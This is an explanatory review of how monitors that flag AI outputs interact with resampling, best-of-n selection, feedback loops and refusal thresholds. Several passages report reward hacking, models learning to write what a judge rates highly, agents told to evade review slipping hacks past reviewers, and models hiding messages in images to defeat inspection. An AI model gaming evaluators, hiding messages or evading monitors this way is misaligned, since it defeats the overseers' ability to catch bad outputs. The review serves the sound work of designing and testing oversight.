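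The idea of limiting the damage from a flawed score by accepting a good enough option predates today's language models. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantilizer". A quantilizer picks at random from the top 10%, say, of a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, instead of taking the action with the highest estimated value. Taylor proved that its expected harm is at most 10 times that of acting on the trusted distribution, or at most 100 times if it picks from the top 1%. These are the 1/P(accept) limits for acceptance rates of 10% and 1%. They hold however the harm is spread across actions, even if all of it comes from one rare action whose score is badly wrong. The same limit would apply to a developer who trained many models and discarded those that a held-out monitor flagged.

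A threshold puts little pressure on the monitor only if most outputs pass it. Accepting one output in 16 can make a miss 16 times as likely, as best-of-16 can. A lenient threshold also makes little use of the score. By the formulas of Beirami and colleagues, a resampled output in the running example would beat a fresh draw from the original model on the monitor's score 51% of the time, compared with up to 94% for best-of-16. If an operator has a score that measures quality, best-of-n may be worth the extra pressure.

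A limit on how much more likely a procedure can make misjudged outputs also limits the average error in the scores of delivered outputs. Let ε² be the score's average squared error on the model's ordinary outputs. If the procedure makes no output more than n times as likely, the average squared error among delivered outputs is at most nε², so the average error is at most ε√n. If quality is measured from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the average error is at most 0.05 for resampling in the running example, 0.2 for best-of-16, and 1 (the full range of the scale) for best-of-400.

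Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive an upper limit on best-of-n's shortfall. One term in the limit shrinks as n grows, because a good output is more likely to be among the draws, and another grows as √(n·ε²). They also prove that best-of-n can do as badly as this limit allows, up to constants and logarithmic factors. They conclude that choosing n involves a tradeoff, because finding good outputs requires a large n while avoiding misjudged ones requires a small n.

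Their remedy separates the two. It accepts each draw with a probability that depends on how far the draw's score exceeds a computed cutoff, and a separate setting caps how much more likely any output can become. The performance guarantee then holds for any number of draws. In a test on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy under the capped method levelled off. A related approach in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also replaces the plain highest score with a pessimistic one, which strictly improves on best-of-n in a simplified mathematical model.

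### How quality falls when a proxy is pushed too far

The classic measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied how true quality changes as a system optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its developers want. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They used this model's labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

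With both methods, true quality rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in true quality with

d(α − β·d) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the KL charge). They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies tolerated more optimisation.

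According to the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 2 nats, which takes about 19 draws, the gain would disappear at 8 nats, which takes about 8,100. Reinforcement learning reaches higher KL divergence by running longer. In the experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no KL penalty, while that of best-of-n grew only with the logarithm of n.

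Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement and to do the same harm, so it does not do more damage at every level of optimisation. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality. They warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because some changes to a model increase divergence without affecting the reward, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. The figures of 0.03 and 1.84 nats are therefore best read alongside the limits on individual misses.

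In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve true quality at a given divergence from the original model. It worked like stopping training early, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings. The result is less encouraging than the lie-detector experiments, where a strong KL penalty helped because the original model was already mostly honest.

Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality.

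Newer work connects the safe amount of optimisation to the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation has nothing reliable left to draw on. Doubling the useful KL budget would therefore take the square of the original number of comparisons, for example 1,000,000 instead of 1,000.

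The experiments varied M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, though ln M itself explained 99.0%. Monitors often learn from labelled examples of misconduct instead of comparisons, so the exact law may not carry over, but it suggests that collecting more labels will be a slow way to make a monitor safe for heavy optimisation.

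### Stopping before the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues studied when true quality turns downward under best-of-n and similar methods. They rank a model's outputs by proxy score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best, and write r(u) for the true quality of an output at rank u. The average quality of what best-of-n delivers is then

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u)·n·u^(n−1) du.

As n grows, this average depends more and more on the top of the ranking. According to their theorem, f has at most one turning point, so quality can change direction at most once. They predict that quality will rise and then fall when true quality increases with the score at the bottom of the ranking and decreases with it at the top.

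The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose the only good outputs are those between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the ranking and those in the top 1%. The share of delivered outputs that are good is then 31% with one draw, 42% with 3, 18% with 15 and 63% with 100, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds when quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. That might plausibly be true of a monitor that ranks most outputs correctly and goes wrong only among those that look most innocent.

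Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true quality, converts the scores to ranks, and finds the turning point, the n at which f stops rising. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks randomly among the n draws but favours higher scores more strongly as λ increases. At λ = 0 the scores have no effect, and at very high λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

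In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of scores. From about n = 50, the tuned softer version achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on preferences with 25% of the labels wrong. In some runs, quality again rose and then fell, and tuning prevented the fall. When a proxy always conflicted with true quality, the best setting was to ignore it.

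HedgeTune requires the true quality of the outputs in its sample, though only once. To use it with a monitor, an operator needs another way to find out which outputs are bad, including the ones the monitor misses. This could come from an expensive human review of a few thousand outputs. The calibration would remain valid only while the model and its traffic stayed much the same. Resampling against a lenient threshold needs no such calibration to keep its pressure low, since the operator can estimate P(accept) by counting how many outputs the monitor flags.

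### Where the limits stop helping

An average acceptance rate can hide prompts on which few outputs pass. If only one sample in 100 passes on a prompt, resampling until one passes makes the user 100 times as likely to receive each bad output that the monitor misses. A low acceptance rate may well also mean that most of the model's samples are bad. Refusal avoids this increase unless users resend the same request, which amounts to resampling.

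The limit also applies to only one decision at a time. If an agent takes 50 steps and the system resamples each step with an acceptance rate of 0.9712, a particular sequence of 50 accepted steps can become 4.3 times as likely. According to MIRI, Taylor likewise found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. They also depend heavily on the distribution they start from. Rejecting outputs has the same weakness, because a model with many undetected bad behaviors will keep them.

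A low KL divergence protects less than a limit on each output does. A trained model could avoid ever being flagged by the monitor while 5% of its outputs are misses, 50 times the rate in the running example. If the rest of its outputs keep their original proportions, its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.18 nats, less than a tenth of the limit for best-of-16.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more extreme version. They treat the proxy's reward as true value plus an error, and assume the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exceedingly rare. A model can then produce outputs with an error of size t about c/t of the time, for any constant c. As t grows, the average reward stays about c higher than before while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. Because c can be arbitrarily large, a model can earn an arbitrarily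 high average reward with almost no divergence and no gain in true value.

Thresholds can fail in the same way. Kwa and colleagues show that if a score's error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, raising the threshold without limit returns the average true value of accepted outputs to what it was with no threshold. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold keeps increasing that average. The two open reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, and a bounded reward rules out the extreme case. Most monitors have bounded scores, but the harm from an output they miss may be unbounded.

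Cohen, Bengio and colleagues give another reason not to rely on KL limits in training in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). They prove that a KL constraint can fail to control an advanced agent if the reference model only predicts what a trusted agent would do. Current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but in an experiment with a language model, the researchers found signs that it could matter in practice.

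All the limits for rejection assume that the model's weights stay fixed, so they no longer hold if a developer trains the model on the outputs that survive, as Meta did with best-of-n outputs for Llama 2. If a model learned to reproduce its best-of-16 outputs exactly in each of three rounds of training, a bad output that the monitor misses could become 4,096 (16³) times as likely.

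## What does regenerating a flagged output achieve?

Regenerating a flagged output mostly helps when the flag was a false alarm. If the flag was correct, the next output will probably be better if the model rarely fails on that request. A model that nearly always fails on it will keep producing bad outputs, and the monitor may eventually miss one.

### The loop and its ceiling

A resampling system repeats the same request after each flag, without mentioning the earlier attempt, until an output passes. Some requests might never produce a passing output, so the system also needs a retry limit, after which it refuses.

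Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance S that a user receives a good output from this loop:

S = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N).

N is the maximum number of attempts, a is the chance that a single output is good and passes the monitor, and s is the chance that a single output passes, whether good or bad. The formula adds the chances of success on each attempt, like the earlier sum for a single miss, but stops after N attempts.

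S is the product of two factors. The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that at least one output passes within N attempts, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the share of passing outputs that are good. More attempts don't change this share, and S can never exceed it.

In the running example, where a is 0.9702 and s is 0.9712, a second attempt raises the number of good answers from 9,702 to 9,981 in 10,000. A third raises it to 9,989, just below the ceiling of 9,990.

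When the check is weaker, the ceiling can be much lower. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. With enough attempts, the model found the right answer at least once on 98% of the problems, but a system that delivered its most common answer was right on only about 43%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that extra samples make it more likely that at least one answer is right, but the system still has to identify it, and most deployed systems have no check that can do so reliably.

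In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit when only the final answer is checked. Human annotators read solutions that had reached the right answer and looked for faulty reasoning, such as a misapplied theorem or two errors that cancelled out. They found faulty reasoning in some of these solutions across different models, problem sets and sampling methods, and using more computation for sampling did not make it significantly rarer.

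### Spread and clustered failures

Iyengar's formula applies to a single request, and a and s can differ greatly between requests. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at MATH problems were correct 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one correct solution for 96% of the problems. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

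This kind of clustering matters even more when the bad outputs that the monitor misses do harm. If the model in the running example has the same 1% chance of a bad output on every prompt, resampling delivers about 10 bad outputs in 10,000, as many as refusal does.

Now suppose the model never fails on 9,889 of the prompts but gives a bad output 90% of the time on the other 111. The average rate of bad outputs is still 1%, and the monitor has the same error rates as before. On each of the 111 prompts, a single attempt has a 9.8% chance of producing a good output that passes the monitor and a 9% chance of producing a bad one that passes. Nearly half of the outputs that pass are therefore bad, so resampling until an output passes delivers about 53 bad outputs. Refusing at the first flag still delivers 10.

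| Failures | Attempts allowed | Bad outputs delivered | Good outputs delivered | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or clustered | 1 (refusal) | 10 | 9,702 | 288 |
| Even | 3 | 10 | 9,989 | 0 |
| Even | No limit | 10 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Clustered | 2 | 18 | 9,905 | 77 |
| Clustered | 3 | 25 | 9,916 | 60 |
| Clustered | No limit | 53 | 9,947 | 0 |

An operator who looks only at first attempts can't tell whether failures are spread evenly across prompts or clustered on difficult ones, because the monitor flags 288 first attempts either way. When those 288 are regenerated, the monitor flags only about 8 of the second attempts if failures are even, but 77 if they are clustered, and about 73 of the 77 come from the difficult prompts. In the clustered case, a first flag is right less than a third of the time, but two flags in a row almost always mean that the prompt is a difficult one.

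### An early filter with real failure rates

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the research group Redwood Research built an early system of this kind (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. A classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced a new injury to a character. These injuries stood in for catastrophic failures. The system generated up to 100 continuations for each prompt and delivered nothing if the classifier rejected them all.

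The filter reduced the share of continuations that contained an injury from 2.4% to an estimated 2 to 5 in 100,000, a reduction by a factor of roughly 500 to 1,100. The estimate depended on which of four versions of the classifier the researchers used.

The researchers achieved this with a very strict threshold, at which the classifiers wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. That false-alarm rate would be far too high for a system that refused at the first flag, but resampling made it tolerable. Human raters preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference in quality.

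The results also contain evidence that rejections cluster on certain prompts. The classifiers rejected about 25% of random continuations but 50% to 60% of those drawn during resampling. The two rates would be the same if every prompt were equally likely to trigger a rejection, but some prompts took far more draws than others. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that a prompt with many injurious continuations might need 20 draws, and that each draw gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake.

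Counting misses among randomly drawn continuations would therefore have given the wrong failure rate. Ziegler and colleagues generated 100 further continuations for each prompt to estimate its chance of acceptance, then weighted each prompt by one divided by that chance. A prompt where only one continuation in 20 passed counted 20 times as much as a prompt where all of them passed. To estimate how a resampling system will perform, an operator has to apply the same correction or test the whole loop of generating, checking and regenerating.

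The low rates are somewhat uncertain because they rest on two or three misses among 2,447 injurious continuations. The researchers warn that a few undiscovered misses on heavily weighted prompts would make the true rate substantially higher. The rates also apply only to ordinary story prompts. Contractors who searched for misses in the final classifier using a purpose-built tool still found one every 26 minutes on average.

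The task also made quality easier to maintain. Ziegler said in the interview that a story can continue in many equally good ways, so discarding half of them does little harm. Ziegler expected such a strict threshold to noticeably reduce quality on a task that requires one particular result.

### How many attempts are worth making

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied how many attempts are worthwhile when a miss carries a penalty. The monitor was the set of unit tests from HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program counted as correct if it passed a much larger set of tests for the same task, so a miss was a program that passed the original tests but failed the larger set.

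Each model generated 200 programs per task, and a simulated system tried up to K of them, delivering the first one to pass. Delivering a good program earned 1 point, delivering a bad one lost between 0 and 8 points, and delivering nothing earned 0. Computation did not affect the score, so only the risk of delivering a bad program could make another attempt a bad idea.

Even so, the best K was often below 10. When the penalty for a miss was 4 points, it was 5 or less for all four models in the comparison. With larger penalties, the best K was sometimes zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all. The share of delivered programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts, although every attempt came from the same unchanged model. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to the models solving easy tasks within a few attempts, so that later attempts went mostly to hard tasks,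 where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. For some models the rise was gradual, and more attempts helped when the penalty for a miss was small.

In the clustered example, a second attempt adds about 203 good outputs and 8 bad ones. By the same scoring, it is worthwhile as long as a bad output does less than 25 times as much harm as a good one does good. A third attempt adds about 11 good outputs and 7 bad ones, so it is worthwhile only if a bad output does less than about 1.7 times as much harm as a good one does good. Later attempts are worse still. Almost all the benefit of resampling comes from the second attempt, which clears up most of the false alarms.

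The number of attempts allowed also affects how strict the monitor should be. Iyengar studied a coding agent on 492 real software issues, with a language model judging its proposed fixes. With one attempt per issue, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct fixes that the agent had no chance to replace. Iyengar's planning method, which uses a small labelled sample to choose settings, chose no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one from four onwards. However, the share of issues resolved treats a wrong fix as no worse than no fix, so an operator worried about dangerous outputs might want a strict threshold even with a single attempt.

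Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weaker models' passing programs were wrong, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any amount of resampling. Iyengar's results seem at first to contradict this, because HumanEval's tests let through only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

The two findings use different denominators. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of programs right and a weak one 10%, and the tests let through 31% and 1.5% of their respective errors. About 3% of the strong model's passing programs would then be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. The tests miss a larger share of the strong model's errors, but it makes far fewer of them. If the operator replaces the model behind a monitor, the old miss rate may no longer apply, and Iyengar advises measuring it again.

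For monitors that give a score, part of the problem may come from the threshold. Iyengar compared two Llama models of different sizes using 19 reward models, and the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often under 16 of them. After Iyengar adjusted the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers would pass, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, no more than chance. This adjustment isn't possible with pass-or-fail tests.

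### Asking more judges

Extra attempts can't raise the ceiling, but an operator might try to raise it by asking several judges about each output and following the majority. This helps if the judges make different mistakes. However, in a collection of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems, a third fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A single judge would probably miss an error in that third, and a majority vote would almost certainly miss it.

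Iyengar derives the exact condition under which a vote makes things worse. Let T_k be the share of good outputs that a majority of k judge calls accepts, and F_k the share of bad outputs. For a given request, the vote lowers the ceiling, compared with a single call, when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

The vote lowers the ceiling if it increases the acceptance of bad outputs by a larger factor than the acceptance of good ones. In Iyengar's example, 40% of a model's outputs are good, and 60% of its bad outputs pass most judge calls. Moving from one call to a very large vote raises the acceptance of bad outputs from 47% to 60% and leaves the acceptance of good ones at 90%, so the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. The ceiling could have risen despite the additional misses if the vote had also made good outputs much more likely to pass.

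Both kinds of result occur with real judges. On the MATH problems, making nine calls to the judge per answer instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and that of right answers by 2.6%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average hardly moved, and the share of problems answered correctly changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right answers by 7%. With up to 64 attempts per question, this added 4.8 percentage points to the share answered correctly.

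Clustering makes such gains hard to predict from averages. Iyengar used the judges' average accuracy to forecast a GPQA improvement of 10.0 points, about twice the real gain. A forecast that accounted for how the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty was 4.6 points. An operator who wants to know whether more judges will help should therefore test them on a labelled sample of real requests, including difficult ones.

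### Retrying with the monitor's complaint

The retries discussed so far repeat the original request unchanged, but a system can also add the monitor's verdict, and perhaps its reasons, to the prompt for the next attempt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a retry with the same prompt and evidence uses no information about the failure. It also warns that faulty feedback, such as feedback from a test that expects the wrong value, can push each revision further from correct behaviour.

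After a complaint, the model no longer draws each attempt from the same distribution, so neither the 1/P(accept) limit on how much more likely a miss can become nor Iyengar's formula applies. The complaint can make a passing output more or less likely to be bad. On the difficult prompts in the clustered example, 48% of the outputs that pass under blind resampling are bad. If the complaint raised the share of good outputs from 10% to 50% and the monitor stayed as accurate, only 9% of the passing retries would be bad. If it left the share of good outputs at 10% but led the model to write bad outputs that the monitor missed half the time, 82% of the passing retries would be bad.

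Some evidence suggests that regenerating flagged outputs reduces reward hacking. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes systems in which one model plans, another writes code and a verifier accepts or rejects the result. When the verifiers only accepted or rejected code, they blocked most reward hacks. When the system also returned their rejections as feedback, hacks in the delivered code became less common with every verifier in the study, and several verifiers reduced them to zero or nearly zero. The information given to the verifiers also mattered a great deal, as most accepted more hacks if they could see that the code had passed the default tests.

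The benefit of feedback may not depend on telling the model what it did wrong. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) examined 252 failed attempts by language models to write programs for a robot. In a failed attempt, the robot might skip the grasp or put an object down in the wrong place. Retrying with feedback recovered from more failures than resampling without it. But feedback from a different failure worked about as well as feedback on the actual one, and so did a fixed set of instructions for each task. If this holds for other tasks, an operator could get much of the benefit by putting better instructions in the original prompt, without revealing anything about the monitor's verdicts.

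Other studies found that models can learn within a single conversation to write what the evaluator rates highly. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* by Pan, He and colleagues (2024), one copy of a language model rated college application essays and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote them, for five rounds. Human annotators scored every version using the same criteria, without seeing the conversation.

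With GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while human ratings fell in the last round. The judge and the human raters agreed only on grammar and punctuation. A third copy of the model, which saw each essay without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so using a model as the judge did not by itself explain the gap. The gap was clear when the writer and the judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, but it was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. The problem was milder with GPT-4, where human ratings lagged behind the judge's but were rising by the end.

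Both models are old, and a writer and judge built from the same model are especially likely to share mistakes. The loop also ran for a fixed number of rounds to push the score ever higher, instead of stopping at a threshold. Still, the result with the third copy suggests an easy precaution, which is to show the deciding monitor each new output without the exchange that led to it.

Optimizing for a score over many rounds can also fail in coding. *SpecBench* (2026) includes earlier work by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues on agents that repeatedly revised code in response to measured performance. The measured score rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms.

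The pressure on the monitor is greatest when a model is actively trying to get past it. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test of agents instructed to evade review. The agents got a hack past the reviewers within five rounds in 40.5% of 79 combinations of model and task when they received detailed feedback, and in 20.3% when they received only a generic rejection. The detailed version also included a history of earlier attempts, so the feedback alone may not explain the difference.

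### Agreement among several models

Every loop described so far depends on a monitor that can recognise bad outputs at least some of the time. For some outputs this may be impossible. For example, a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image so that no practical inspection can reveal it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes replacing the monitor with agreement among several models, on the grounds that an output is more likely to be safe if other models could easily have produced it too.

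The operator needs k models and assumes that at least h of them are safe, without having to know which ones. In each round, the system picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then computes how likely each of the k models was to produce exactly that output, and accepts it with probability

(average of the h lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the system rejects the output, it tries again, and after R rounds without success it refuses.

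Suppose one of three models produces a particular image with a hidden message 90% of the time, and the other two, which are safe, would each produce it 0.1% of the time. The system draws the image in about 30% of rounds but accepts it only 0.33% of those times, so its chance of delivering the image is 0.1% per round, the same as a safe model's. Kalai and colleagues prove that over R rounds, the chance of delivering a bad output is at most R times the h safest models' average chance of producing one. This holds for any definition of "bad", even if nobody has written it down.

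The drawback is that the method may refuse to answer when the safe models disagree. Their overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of the two safe models' probabilities. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no outputs in common. With an overlap of 0.2, the chance of refusal after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% after 10 rounds and 1.5% after 40. However, after 40 rounds the limit on risk has grown to 40 times the safe models' risk.

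In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources always hid a made-up credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its refusal rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. Kalai and colleagues present this as a check that the method works as expected, since the unsafe source was simple and 30 prompts can't rule out a failure rate of up to 12%.

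A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), aims to reduce refusals. Its algorithm keeps the outputs it rejects. After the last round, it flips a coin and either refuses or delivers one of the rejected outputs on which the models agreed most. More users get an answer, but the additional answers are outputs that failed the acceptance test.

Long text is harder for this method than images or short answers. Two harmless language models can word the same reply in so many ways that neither is likely to produce the other's exact text, so the system would refuse almost every time. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap where the answer has a narrow form, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. If the same prompt leads most of the models to produce the same bad output, the system delivers it, a weakness the method shares with panels of judges.

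## When is it right to refuse instead of answering?

A system that regenerates flagged outputs eventually has to stop retrying and refuse, while one without retries refuses at the first flag. Refusing is right when the output is likely enough to be bad. That threshold depends on how much harm a bad output does compared with the benefit of a good one.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of identifying it. Some characters were spoiled by poor printing or by noise in the machine. Chow assigned a loss to every possible decision, including rejection, and derived the system with the lowest expected loss. An alternative version minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate. The result, now known as Chow's rule, is to reject a case when the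 probability of an error exceeds a fixed threshold.

For a monitor, the threshold takes two lines to derive. Let p be the probability that an output is bad, B the benefit of delivering a good output and H the harm of delivering a bad one. Delivering the output is worth (1 − p)·B − p·H on average, and refusing is worth nothing. Refusing is therefore better when

p > B / (B + H).

In the running example, 90 of the 288 flagged outputs are bad, so p is 31%. Delivering all 288 would bring 198 benefits and 90 harms, so refusing them is better if H is more than 2.2 times B. If refusing also does some damage, C, by annoying the user or wasting earlier work, the threshold for p rises to (B + C)/(B + H). If C is half of B, H would have to be more than 3.8 times B.

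The 31% figure is an average, but the rule applies to each output separately. The lower threshold considered at the start of the example flagged another 302 outputs, of which only 5 were bad. Refusing those is worthwhile only if a bad output does more than 59 times as much harm as a good one does good. An operator who puts that ratio at 10 should refuse any output with more than a 9% chance of being bad. The 590 flagged outputs together exceed that cutoff, since 16% of them are bad, but the additional 302 fall well below it, since fewer than 2% of them are. An operator who looked only at the average would refuse those 302 as well, blocking 297 good outputs to stop 5 bad ones.

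Chow's rule also needs the right value of p, and a monitor's score is rarely a probability. A score of 0.8 may mean that 80% of such outputs are bad, or 5%, depending on the base rate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case. Separate thresholds also suit a monitor because H varies. If a bad answer about weapons does 1,000 times as much harm as a good one does good, the system should refuse when the probability of a bad answer is above about 0.1%. If the ratio is only 2, as for a sloppy piece of code, it should refuse above about 33%.

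### Risk and coverage

Operators often can't put a number on H, so researchers usually plot the available choices and leave the valuation to the user. The standard framework is selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010, among others. A selective predictor consists of a model that produces answers and a selector that decides whether to deliver each one. Researchers judge it by its coverage and its risk, the average loss among the requests it answers. When every bad output counts as a loss of 1, risk is the share of delivered outputs that are bad.

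| Threshold in the running example | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 100% | 1.00% |
| Original threshold | 97.12% | 0.10% |
| Lower threshold | 94.10% | 0.05% |

Moving the threshold through all its values traces a risk–coverage curve. Here the first 3% of refusals remove nine tenths of the risk, and the next 3% remove half of the small remainder. To compare whole curves, researchers use the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC:

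AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc,

where r(c) is the risk at coverage c. Lower is better. If the scores were random, refusing would leave the risk unchanged at every coverage, and the AURC would equal the model's overall error rate e. With perfect scores it would fall to e + (1 − e)·ln(1 − e). For a model that is wrong 40% of the time, those two values are 0.40 and 0.09. The measure also gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels no company would accept, so an operator who can afford to refuse 3% of requests should compare monitors at 97% coverage instead.

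*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) used AURC to test whether a model can act as its own monitor. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then judged whether its answer was correct, and the probability it gave to "True" became the score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AURC of 0.364 when the score was based on the average log-probability of the words in the chosen answer, and 0.143 when it judged its own answers. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the AURC fell only from 0.416 to 0.371.

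Smaller or differently trained models did worse. On TruthfulQA, a correct answer from TinyLlama scored higher than a wrong one only 36% of the time, so refusing its least confident answers would have removed more correct ones than refusing at random. A model that has learned a misconception will probably rate it as correct when asked to check. Phalod also found that the total log-probability, rather than the average, was often the better score to use in practice, and it doesn't require a second question.

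### Refusing by threshold or by training

A developer can also train a model to decline questions it would get wrong. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with selective answering, in which the model always writes an answer and a separate score determines whether the user sees it. Here the score serves as the monitor, and a bad output is a wrong answer to a factual question.

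Studies of the two approaches have tended to report single numbers that can't settle which is better. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Over all questions, the cautious model states falsehoods 0.05% of the time and the other 8%, but the cautious one also gives correct answers to only 4.95%, against 72%. The second model might be just as accurate if it answered only its most confident 5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that selective answering refused exactly as many questions as the trained model did. At a given coverage c, the risk then splits exactly into parts:

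r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c)·G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. G_dis is the share of refused questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the running example, G_ans is zero because refusal doesn't change the remaining answers, and G_dis is 31%. The formula then gives the same risk as before, 0.10%.

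The main comparison was with TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. When both answered the same share of questions, TruthRL had a lower risk of error than selective answering with the same starting model. But it was no better at choosing which questions to decline. The starting model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined, compared with 84.6% of those declined using a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's advantage came from answering the remaining questions better.

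Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and afterwards applied a threshold to a probe's score to decide when to abstain. The average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at matched coverage, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other abstention methods. The advantage over TruthRL came from the one reasoning model in the study; on the other two models, the risk was 0.3 points higher. Accuracy training sometimes damaged the model's own signs of confidence, but the probe still worked because the researchers refitted it to the trained model. The result may not carry over to reward hacking, because the models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and their bad outputs were honest mistakes.

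By Chow's rule, a model that gets no reward for declining should decline when its chance of error exceeds 50%. Raising the reward for declining to 0.5 should lower that threshold to 25%, and cutting it to −0.5 should raise it to 75%. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL models with all three rewards, and in eight of nine settings the share of questions the models answered differed by less than 5 percentage points. An operator who wanted a more cautious system would have got it by moving the threshold directly, but not by retraining with a different reward.

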